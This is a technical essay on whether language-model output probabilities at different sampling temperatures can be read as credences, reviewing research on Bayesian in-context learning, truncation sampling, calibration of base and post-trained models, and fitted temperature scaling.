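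A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes. Anyone who thinks the tosses come from one coin with a fixed but unknown bias has to treat them as exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) take as their starting point in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Anyone who treats an unending series of tosses as exchangeable predicts exactly as if she had started with some opinion about the bias and updated it by Bayes' rule. The predictions at T = 0.5 are not exchangeable, so no opinion about a coin's bias would produce them.

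Falck and colleagues focus on the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. It says that, on average, a forecaster's prediction shouldn't change merely because she imagines tosses she hasn't seen. After one head, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on both the next toss and the one after. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.82, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The tempered forecaster expects to become more confident of heads without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its predictions by querying itself.

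More evidence doesn't repair the damage. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, the predictions at T = 1 approach 0.70 as the tosses accumulate, but the predictions at T = 0.5 approach 0.845 and stay there. The contrast is sharper when the model continues the sequence from its own predictions. At T = 1 the share of heads settles at some value, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. At any lower temperature the model eventually produces only heads or only tails, for ever. At any higher temperature the share of heads always approaches one half. (These are standard results about urns in which the chance of drawing a colour grows as a power of the number of balls of that colour.)

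Whether real models treat evidence in this way is an empirical question, and some popular tests can't detect a wrong temperature. The tempered rule still depends only on the number of heads and tails so far, so it gives the same prediction after HT as after TH. But it wrongly makes the probability of future outcomes depend on their order. After one head, "heads then tails" has a probability of 0.08 and "tails then heads" has 0.10. A theorem by Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini, which *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) applies to language models, requires symmetry in both the past and the future. Many experiments check only the past, and Laplace's rule would pass such tests at any temperature. For example, *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering 20 examples hardly changed the predictions of a network trained for Bayesian prediction.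 *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports much the same for models trained to imitate people's judgements of similarity.

Falck and colleagues also gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families a list of 50 tosses and had each model continue it 200 times. When the continuations were 25 tosses long, most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian forecaster would produce, although GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were more frequent at 100 tosses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models with post-training, generally did worst. The test requires sampling at T = 1, because a perfect Bayesian sampled at T = 0.5 would fail it.

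In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem on ordinary questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a single list. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove that the model has it.

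Order also affects predictions at T = 1, if only slightly. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that reordering the examples in a prompt changes a model's next-token probabilities, which rules out exact exchangeability. They measured the models' log loss on a simulated coin after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' probabilities. After 256 outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian forecaster's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher (a bit is 0.693 nats). For comparison, reading Laplace's rule at T = 0.5 would add about 0.10 bits per toss in the long run, averaged over all possible biases. So the models' departures from the Bayesian answer were several times smaller than the error that a temperature of 0.5 would add to a perfect forecaster.

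*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona et al., 2025) found that models often start with a bias towards one side of the coin but then update in a broadly Bayesian way. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) read the probabilities of seven post-trained models directly and compared them with Laplace's rule over 100 tosses. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. Laplace's rule would show the same patterns at temperatures above and below 1, respectively. A post-trained model's probabilities can therefore look as if the temperature had been changed even at T = 1. The coin example shows that changing the temperature would make a good Bayesian forecaster worse, but it doesn't show that a particular model is such a forecaster at T = 1.

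### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Top-k and top-p sampling discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Unlike a change of temperature, this distortion can't be undone, because it sets some probabilities to exactly 0 and their original values can't be worked out from the rest. In the example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Rome", top-k sampling with k = 1 gives Rome a probability of 1. In the coin example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 10/11, or about 0.909, after nine heads in a row. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would then discard tails, because heads alone exceeds 0.9. A forecaster with those credences would be certain of heads, and a single tail would give her an infinite log loss.

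Temperature and top-p also interact. If "Yes" has probability 0.70 and "No" has 0.30, top-p sampling with p = 0.8 keeps both at T = 1. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.5, "Yes" rises to 0.845 and top-p discards "No". Keeling and Street's advice about temperature therefore goes with their advice to discard no tokens, which is equivalent to setting p = 1. A researcher who sets T = 1 but leaves a cut-off in place is still sampling from a different distribution than the model's own.

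### Is the distribution at T = 1 already distorted?

Top-p sampling became popular because of the opposite complaint. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), where they argued that text sampled from the full distribution goes wrong because of an unreliable tail of many thousands of tokens, which are each very unlikely but together have too much probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang developed the idea in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022). They treat a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution that spreads some probability everywhere, and truncation as an attempt to remove the smoothing. If they are right, the probabilities at T = 1 are distorted too, and discarding unlikely tokens brings them closer to the true distribution.

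Log loss does encourage this kind of smoothing, because the penalty for giving almost no probability to a token that then appears is much larger than the penalty for giving a little to tokens that could never come next. Putting 0.5% of the probability on such impossible tokens adds only −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats per token, to the loss. Yet over 200 tokens, a 0.5% chance of an absurd token at each step adds up to a 63% chance of at least one. A model can therefore have a very good log loss and still write badly when one samples from its full distribution.

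This is a strong argument about writing but a weaker one about credences. Suppose the tail tokens have a 1% chance of appearing in half of all contexts and no chance in the other half, and the model can't tell which contexts are which. Its best forecast is 0.5% everywhere. A writer is better off leaving those tokens out, since an absurd word does more harm than a missed rare one. But 0.5% is the right credence given the model's information, so truncating it to 0 would be overconfident.

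If the tail were too heavy on average, a slightly lower temperature would usually reduce the loss, because it shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. In Cao and colleagues' tests, however, even a temperature of 0.95 raised the loss. Shih and colleagues had earlier found that lower temperatures also made text from GPT-2 large less like human text. Its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.76 at T = 1 to 0.57 at T = 0.8 and 0.00 at T = 0. Neither result shows whether truncation would improve the probabilities, because truncation removes the tail without changing the ratios among the tokens it keeps. Log loss can't test this either, since it becomes infinite as soon as a discarded token appears in real text.

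The tail barely changes a credence read directly from the probability of a one-token answer. If the true probability of "Yes" is 0.70 and the model spreads 0.5% over other tokens, "Yes" gets about 0.697, and comparing only "Yes" and "No" removes that error. A temperature of 0.5 would move the same answer to 0.845. The tail is a much bigger problem in a long sampled answer, because one absurd token can make everything after it go wrong. This may partly explain why Braverman and colleagues and Cao and colleagues saw entropy climb when models continued from their own output. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust credences inferred from long answers sampled at T = 1, but little reason to distrust the probability of a one-token answer.

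More recent work points to a different weakness in the T = 1 distribution. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a language model of a common type can confidently copy a long enough string of digits, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on its average log loss. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using long rows of zeros and the same rows with the last digit changed to 1. As the rows grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, but the average losses on the two kinds of row grew closer, because one bad prediction in a long row barely changes the average. In such cases the model ranks the wrong token first, and changing the temperature cannot correct that.

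## Are base models calibrated at temperature 1?

Log loss pushes a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, but matching those frequencies doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early study, compared the probabilities that models such as Google's T5 gave to candidate answers with how often those answers were correct, and found a poor match.

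Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results from Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They listed the possible answers under each question with labels such as (A) and (B), and read off the probability of each label. The bigger models were well calibrated on many varied multiple-choice tests, and calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The largest model also did well at judging whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

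Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial that the options appear in the prompt, because otherwise the probability of "Washington" depends partly on how likely the model is to write "George Washington, the first US president" instead. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because the models gave that option too little probability.

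All of this concerns next-token calibration, where the answer is a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues regard this kind of calibration as well supported for base models, and cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among other work. But a model can word the answers to most questions in many ways. There was no particular reason to expect calibration for these questions, since nothing in training rewards a model for getting the total probability of all the wordings of an answer right.

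### Fifty answers to each question

In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues tested this directly. They gave a model five worked examples followed by a question, sampled 50 responses at T = 1, and sorted the responses into answer classes. For maths problems, software usually extracted the final answer. For other questions, a second language model, Qwen3-14B, shortened each response to its core (for instance, "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle") and judged which shortened answers were equivalent.

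The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest class. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70, however they are worded. The answer counts as correct if the largest class matches the reference answer. As before, the model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

Fifty samples give only a rough estimate for any one question, with a standard error of about 0.065 if the true share is 0.70. But the calibration measure averages over as many as 10,000 questions per dataset, and more samples would probably have changed little. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model and found that the gains in calibration began to level off after about 10.

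Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, after reasoning step by step.

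Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The table gives calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2. The error is a smoothed average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.02 means a typical gap of about two percentage points.

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning first | Post-trained, short answer | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning first |
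| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

On the same dataset, the base versions of Mistral-Small-24B and Mixtral-8x7B had errors between 0.019 and 0.043 for direct answers.

The similar results for short answers and sentences support the earlier argument that an answer's total probability at T = 1 shouldn't depend on how many wordings it has. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the sentence structure of their worked examples to encourage varied phrasing, and the base models stayed calibrated.

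Size made no clear difference either, as models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but on multiple-choice questions. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. A base model can therefore be wrong very often and still be calibrated, if it spreads its probability over many different answers when it is likely to be wrong.

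The test covers only the model's most common answer to each question. In the earlier example, where a model names Fincher in 40% of its responses, Coppola in 35% and Tarantino in 25%, it checks whether most common answers with a 40% share are right 40% of the time, but it doesn't check the 35% or 25% shares. Nakkiran and colleagues think that calibration of the whole distribution is too much to expect when there are many possible answers. The evidence therefore supports treating the most common answer's share as a credence more strongly than it supports treating the other shares that way.

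### Why training on tokens might calibrate answers

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it has 70% confidence in an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that it could then lower its log loss in an obvious way, by reducing the probability of every string in the largest answer class on those questions. Multiplying those probabilities by 0.643 and rescaling turns 0.70 into 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60, which lowers the loss by an average of about 0.023 nats per answer. This extends the argument of Błasiok and colleagues, described earlier, from yes-or-no forecasts to whole answers.

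More generally, let c be the confidence, and let τ be any function that takes a confidence and returns a number between −1 and 1. The adjustment multiplies the probability of each string in the largest class by exp(τ(c)), leaves the other strings alone, and rescales. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that a model is perfectly calibrated on a dataset exactly when no adjustment of this form would lower its log loss there. Slightly raising the weight of the largest class at a given confidence level changes the loss at a rate proportional to confidence minus accuracy at that level. These rates are all zero only when confidence equals accuracy at every level, and because the loss is convex, larger adjustments can't lower it then.

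The theorem holds for any way of grouping strings, including groupings that have nothing to do with meaning. What has to be explained is why training would remove the errors for this grouping in particular. A model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer it has to change the probability of each token according to where that token leads. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the rule. Let g be the probability that the response will end up in the largest class if a certain token comes next. The token's probability should then be multiplied by

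1 + (exp(τ(c)) − 1) × g

and the results rescaled. In the example, exp(τ(c)) is 0.643. A first token of "Paris" always leads to a Paris answer, so g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. "The" could begin a sentence with either answer, and if g is 0.7 its factor is 0.75. So a model can make the adjustment only if it can tell, before it has written anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

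Only part of this explanation is proved. Theorem 7 has a full proof, as does Theorem 10, which shows that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had the values of g. But training won't necessarily find such a circuit. The explanation assumes that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues support this assumption with a weaker theorem by Błasiok and others, which shows, roughly, that if small networks can compute an improvement, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks will already have captured it. The assumption is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be close to perfect. However, the gain is only 0.023 nats over a whole answer, and questions and answers are a small part of the training text.

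The argument also addresses the earlier worry that a model could be overconfident about films and underconfident elsewhere, with the errors cancelling on average. If a model can recognise a trivia question, it can also learn an adjustment that applies only to trivia questions, so training should remove overconfidence there too. Nakkiran and colleagues show that Theorem 7 extends to such adjustments. But the argument still holds only if the questions resemble the training text and the reference answers are like those the text gives. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but the correct answer was listed among the options.

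Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation without using any correct answers. They took Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added an adapter to each, a small set of extra weights that takes little compute to train. They trained the adapter to respond to a GSM8K question immediately with the final answers the original model would give, in the same proportions. If the original model normally reasoned first, the adapter had to produce those answers without the reasoning. They then measured how far the adapter's answer distribution was from the original model's on questions held back from training.

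Five model sizes and three answer styles gave 15 cases. As the explanation predicts, calibration was good where the adapter closely matched the model's answers and poor elsewhere. But the poor cases were the ones with step-by-step reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in sentences, so most of the correlation comes from the contrast between reasoning and answering directly. Any other difference between those two conditions could also produce it.

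### What post-training does to the result

The explanation depends on log loss, or at least on some strictly proper penalty. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training with rewards or preferences, though it doesn't rule calibration out. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised post-training, and one with the same supervised training followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised post-training uses log loss on example answers. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. This is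 what one would expect if the choice of loss affects calibration more than the change from text predictor to assistant does, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO version also had more training than the others.

Nakkiran and colleagues have changed how they summarize this result. In their preprint, they attribute the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, but in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader wording fits DPO better, since DPO doesn't sample from the model and reward it as ordinary reinforcement learning does. But it obscures the point of the Mistral comparison, where supervised instruction tuning did much less harm to calibration.

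An overconfident model's error can't exceed the share of questions it gets wrong, so the table's error of 0.94 for post-trained Qwen3-4B means that the model was right on at most about 6% of the problems while giving nearly the same answer every time. Nakkiran and colleagues say they discarded longer responses because Qwen models often reasoned even when asked for a single word. Some of the error may therefore come from how these models handle the format rather than from confidence in a mathematical answer.

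Other methods also support the general pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found that post-trained models were significantly worse calibrated than base models with all three, regardless of chat format.

### When the model reasons first

Base models also became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, and post-training can't be the cause because they haven't had any. In the table, their calibration error rises from about 0.02 when they answer immediately to above 0.20 when they reason first. The maths problems were the same in both cases, so maths itself isn't the cause.

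The proposed explanation is that a model that needs to reason usually can't predict its final answer at the start. This makes it hard for the model to learn which early tokens to make more or less likely to correct its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that reasoning is useful for the same reason, since it produces answers that the model couldn't have given immediately.

Surprisingly, the base models became underconfident. Suppose that on every problem in a set, each attempt has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and the other attempts go wrong in many different ways. In 50 attempts, about 30 will agree on the right answer, and no wrong answer will get more than a few. The most common answer is then right on practically every problem, but its share is only about 0.60, so the model looks underconfident by about 40 percentage points. Something like this happened on GSM8K,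 where the most common answer was almost always right but often had a weak lead.

Errors in direct answers don't cancel the way errors in reasoning do. If a model gives "Paris" in 60% of its direct answers, the other 40% reflects something the model hasn't learned, and drawing more answers won't show whether Paris is correct. In reasoning, much of the spread comes from slips that differ between attempts, and a majority vote removes them. The share of reasoning attempts that reach a given answer therefore measures how reliable a single attempt is, and the majority answer can deserve much more confidence than that.

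This is a difficulty for anyone who reads credences from repeated sampling, whatever the temperature. A person who did a long sum 50 times and got the same result 30 times, with the rest scattered, would be nearly certain of that result. In a related result, Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models were better at judging whether one of their own answers was right after being shown five of them, sampled at T = 1. The benefit was smaller for long answers such as worked maths solutions and code. A model's judgement after seeing several attempts can therefore differ from the share of attempts that agree.

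Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so reasoning doesn't always shift confidence in the same direction. Results on two maths datasets also don't show what happens elsewhere. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, treats as an open question whether the calibration of short answers carries over to reasoning with many dependent steps.

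### Would another temperature do as well?

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled only at T = 1, although they list temperature as something that may affect calibration. No later study seems to have compared the calibration of the same base models on the same questions at several temperatures. The results therefore show that T = 1 works well for direct answers, but not whether another temperature would work as well or better.

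The missing comparison matters less for one-token answers, because temperature changes average confidence but not accuracy, so the two can match at only one temperature. If base models are calibrated on multiple-choice questions at T = 1, they can't be calibrated on them at any other temperature.

How narrowly this fixes the temperature depends on the size of the calibration error. If two options have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at T = 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.72 at T = 0.9, 0.74 at T = 0.8 and 0.845 at T = 0.5. A calibration error of 0.02 is therefore small enough to rule out T = 0.5 but too large to distinguish T = 0.9 from T = 1.

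For longer answers, the effect of temperature on calibration is harder to predict except at the extremes, because changing the temperature can change which answer class is largest, and with it the accuracy. As T approaches 0, the model gives the same response every time, so its confidence is 1 on every question and it is calibrated only if it never makes a mistake. At a very high temperature, the model can be nearly calibrated just by producing nonsense. If all 50 responses are different nonsense, the largest class has a share of 0.02 and an accuracy of about 0, a gap of only two percentage points.

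*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) sampled from several models, some already post-trained, at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. It measured how well the outputs followed a target distribution, not whether answers were right. At T = 5, though, Qwen3-4B produced essentially no valid output. Calibration alone therefore can't determine a temperature for open questions, which also requires a measure that rewards informative answers, such as log loss.

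Cao and colleagues compared temperatures on base models, but they tested whether the entropy of the text a model generates equals its log loss on human text. Lower temperatures reduced the gap between the two, and the temperature that closed it was similar for models of different sizes. By this standard, the right temperature for long text is below 1, even though lowering the temperature increases log loss. But the gap grows with the length of the output, so it matters little for an answer of a few words.

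Reasoned answers probably favour a lower temperature as well. If a base model's majority answer is nearly always right but makes up only 60% of the samples, sharpening the distribution should usually increase that share and bring confidence closer to accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't try this, but if it works, the same model would be best calibrated at about T = 1 for direct answers and at some lower temperature for reasoned ones. Lamb and colleagues criticise fixing one temperature in advance, and report better calibration with a fitted one. Anyone who takes the calibrated temperature to be the credence temperature would then have to say which kind of answer counts, whereas the training temperature is the same for both.

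## Could the right temperature be one fitted to data?

The case for a fitted temperature starts from the idea that credences should match the evidence. Someone who learns that only 70% of the predictions she makes with 90% confidence come true should lower her confidence in them. On this view, the right temperature for reading a model's credences is the one at which its probabilities match how often it is right. The choice is not arbitrary, because on almost any set of questions a single temperature minimises log loss.

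Fitting the temperature to data avoids two difficulties with using the training temperature. If a company doubles its model's output weights, the fitted temperature doubles too and the fitted probabilities stay the same, so nobody needs to know how the developer scaled the logits. Two networks with identical weights also get the same fitted temperature on the same questions, even if their developers trained them at different temperatures.

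A defender of a fitted temperature can also argue that the case for T = 1 already rests on fit to data, because T = 1 is the training temperature and minimises log loss on the training text. If fit is what matters, it seems odd to prefer a fit to web pages and novels over a fit to questions with known answers, when we want credences about the answers.

### Fitting a temperature step by step

The method became popular for classifiers after Chuan Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* in 2017. For a language model giving one-token answers, it works like this:

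1. Collect questions with known answers, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run the model on the rest and record its logits.
3. For a candidate T, compute the average log loss on the correct answers.
4. Search for the T with the lowest average loss, leaving the model's weights alone.
5. Check the calibration at that T on the questions set aside.

Suppose a model favours one of two answers by 2 logits on every question, as in the earlier example, but is right only 70% of the time. At T = 1 its probability is 0.88 and its average loss is 0.727 nats. The loss is lowest when the probability is 0.70, which requires T = 2 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 2.36 and gives a loss of 0.611. At T = 2 or T = 3 the loss is less than 0.004 nats higher. With only 100 questions, a sampling error of one standard error in the accuracy would move the fitted temperature to about 1.9 or 3.1. With 2,000 questions, it would move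 it to about 2.2 or 2.5.

For longer answers, researchers usually still fit the temperature to individual tokens. They give the model the question and the start of the reference answer, compute the log loss on each next token, and fit one temperature to all of them. They then sample at that temperature, group the responses into answer classes, and measure calibration on those classes. But this temperature is fitted to predict the wording of the reference answer, so it may not be the best one for answer classes.

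### Evidence from question answering

Fitting a temperature to data often works anyway. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied pre-trained and fine-tuned models in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* and concluded that a single temperature, "when appropriately applied", improves calibration over answer classes. They ran a more extensive test in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (April 2026).

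The later study fitted temperatures on about 60,000 questions from each of three datasets, used 2,000 more to choose between versions of the fit, and tested on another 2,000. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test what a model remembers, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. The models gave ten responses per question. The table shows results for the simplest of seven measures of confidence, the share of responses in an answer class. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

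| Dataset | Model | Fitted T | Error at fitted T | Errors at the two fixed temperatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.26 | 0.049 | 0.070 and 0.184 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.80 | 0.080 | 0.165 and 0.308 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral-8B | 1.18 | 0.064 | 0.062 and 0.175 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.00 | 0.057 | 0.158 and 0.356 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.41 | 0.155 | 0.319 and 0.487 |
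| Natural Questions | Ministral-8B | 1.70 | 0.055 | 0.087 and 0.300 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.38 | 0.049 | 0.042 and 0.047 |
| SQuAD | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.75 | 0.058 | 0.050 and 0.051 |
| SQuAD | Ministral-8B | 1.09 | 0.104 | 0.060 and 0.081 |

The fixed temperatures are 0.5 and 1. In the first six rows, the published tables list the larger error under T = 1, but the two labels are probably swapped. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was 1.00 under five of the seven measures, so the error should be close to the one listed for T = 1. Under four of those five measures, it was instead within 0.001 of the one listed for T = 0.5. If the labels are swapped, T = 1 gave much less error than T = 0.5 on the first two datasets, and fitting usually reduced the error further.

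On SQuAD, where the models answered about 95% of questions correctly, fitting the temperature made calibration slightly worse for all three models. It also gave Llama a worse Brier score than either fixed temperature. So even a temperature fitted to 60,000 questions from the same dataset can give worse probabilities for answer classes than the unadjusted model does.

All three models are post-trained. Lamb and colleagues call the uncorrected versions "base", but they use the word to mean "not recalibrated". Their results therefore don't conflict with the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that base models giving direct answers are well calibrated at T = 1. We would expect fitted temperatures above 1 if post-training had made the models overconfident.

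*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, May 2026) found similar variation on a very different task. It tested oracles, which are language models trained to describe what is going on inside another model. Each oracle had to name a secret word using the internal activations of a second model that had learned to hint at the word without ever naming it. The oracle's confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, and there were 6,000 samples per oracle.

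| Oracle | Best temperature tested | Error there | Error at T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.3 | 0.117 | 0.134 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.75 | 0.040 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.0 | 0.077 | 0.147 |

These oracles are also post-trained chat models, with a small set of extra weights. For Qwen3.6-27B, 2.0 was the highest temperature tried, so the best value may be higher. Torrielli and colleagues recommend T = 1 to anyone without labelled examples, because its worst error across the four oracles was lower than that of any other method for free-text answers. When labels are available, they choose the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy, and they report that five labelled words are enough. The gain can be small, though. For Gemma-3-27B, using five labelled words reduced the error on the remaining words from 0.135 to 0.124.

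### Is the fitted temperature a property of the model?

The fitted temperature depends on the questions used to fit it. All three models in the 2026 question-answering study had higher fitted temperatures on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, and all three were less accurate on Natural Questions. If the fitted temperature showed how a model's logits correspond to its credences, it should stay roughly the same across question sets.

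The question of who directed *Fight Club* could easily appear in either dataset. If Llama's logit for Fincher were 2 higher than its logit for a single rival, its credence in Fincher would be 0.83 at the temperature fitted to TriviaQA and 0.73 at the one fitted to Natural Questions. The film, the question and the weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how Llama did on thousands of other questions.

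A researcher could push the fitted temperature much further by choosing questions that mislead the model. If the model favors one of two answers by 2 logits on every question but is right only half the time, the fitted temperature is infinite. If it is right less than half the time, no positive temperature can calibrate it. A defender could insist on a sample that represents some population, such as the questions that users ask. But then, if users started asking harder chemistry questions, the fitted temperature would change, and so would the model's credence about Fincher.

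The fitted temperature also depends on how one measures success. For Gemma-3-27B in the oracle study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest at T = 1.3, while log loss and the Brier score were lowest at T = 1. For Qwen3.6-27B, confidence was best calibrated at T = 2, but it separated right answers from wrong ones best at T = 0.5. The oracle's accuracy fell from 22.5% at T = 1 to 17.2% at T = 2. Of these criteria, log loss is the best justified, since it is strictly proper and matches the training loss. But choosing log loss still leaves open which questions to use.

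In the question-answering study, the fitted temperature for Qwen on TriviaQA ranged from 1.32 to 2.07 across the seven confidence measures. This is partly because Lamb and colleagues tried two kinds of loss and picked the result with the best Brier score for each measure separately. The first was ordinary log loss. The second applies log loss where the model's top token is correct and pushes the probabilities towards uniform where it is wrong, with a number α setting the balance. With a large vocabulary, the ideal probability under the second loss for a top token that is right 70% of the time is 0.88 if α is 0.25, 0.70 if α is 0.5, and 0.44 if α is 0.75. Lamb and colleagues tried all three values, so some of their fits were optimised towards probabilities that differ from the true frequencies.

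Averaging over several temperatures still requires somebody to choose the range and the weights. In the first example, where "Yes" leads by 2 logits, its average probability over T = 0.5, 1 and 2 is 0.86. If the weights depend on how well each temperature fits a dataset, the average also depends on the dataset.

### Why only a temperature?

The idea that credences should fit the evidence gives no reason to prefer adjusting the temperature over the many other ways to correct a probability, some of which fit better. If fitting the evidence is what makes a number a credence, we should use the correction that fits best, whether or not it adjusts the temperature.

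The strongest evidence that one temperature can fit badly comes from tasks where researchers know the right distribution exactly. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (May 2026) tested 12 post-trained models on generating random numbers from distributions such as a Poisson with a mean of 4. It compared changing the temperature with fine-tuning on other distributions. The error was the typical distance between the model's numbers and the target's, relative to the width of the target. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced Qwen3-14B's error from 0.246 to 0.209, while two kinds of fine-tuning reduced it to about 0.10 and 0.12. At T = 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time.

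The researchers then picked the best temperature separately for each prompt, after seeing the results. Even with this unfair advantage, adjusting the temperature did worse than both kinds of fine-tuning on all but two of the 12 models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B. Temperature preserves the ranking of tokens, so a model that prefers 7 when it should choose evenly between ten numbers can only approach an even choice as T goes to infinity, and at such high temperatures it also produces nonsense.

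The result doesn't show that a temperature fits credences badly, because these models were following an instruction to be random rather than expressing confidence in an answer. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning is a better way to read credences. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fine-tuned model's output may reflect credences that the original model never had.

More flexible corrections can calibrate worse than a single temperature. Lamb and colleagues also tested a small added network that chooses a temperature for each position in the text. It often reached nearly zero loss in training, but on Natural Questions it gave Llama a calibration error of 0.149, compared with 0.057 for a single temperature. They suspect that the network learned to predict punctuation and filler words, which are common and have little to do with whether an answer is right. The risk of overfitting is a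 good practical reason to prefer a single temperature, but it doesn't show that dividing the logits by that temperature reveals a belief.

### The overconfident forecaster

If a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on 70 of them, anyone planning a picnic should treat her next "90%" as 70%. The correction improves the planner's estimate of the weather, but it doesn't show what the forecaster believed.

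She may really have been 90% confident. In that case she would have paid 85 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rained, and lost 15 cents a ticket on average. Or she may have been 70% confident and said 90% because viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. Then she would have turned the ticket down. Her record and the correction are the same in both cases, but the corrected figure matches her credence only in the second.

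Fitting a temperature treats every model like the forecaster who exaggerates. It attributes any general gap between confidence and accuracy to the scale of the logits, and none of it to the model being overconfident. That may be right for some models, but we can't establish it from a record of right and wrong answers, just as we can't tell from the rainfall record whether the forecaster exaggerates or is overconfident.

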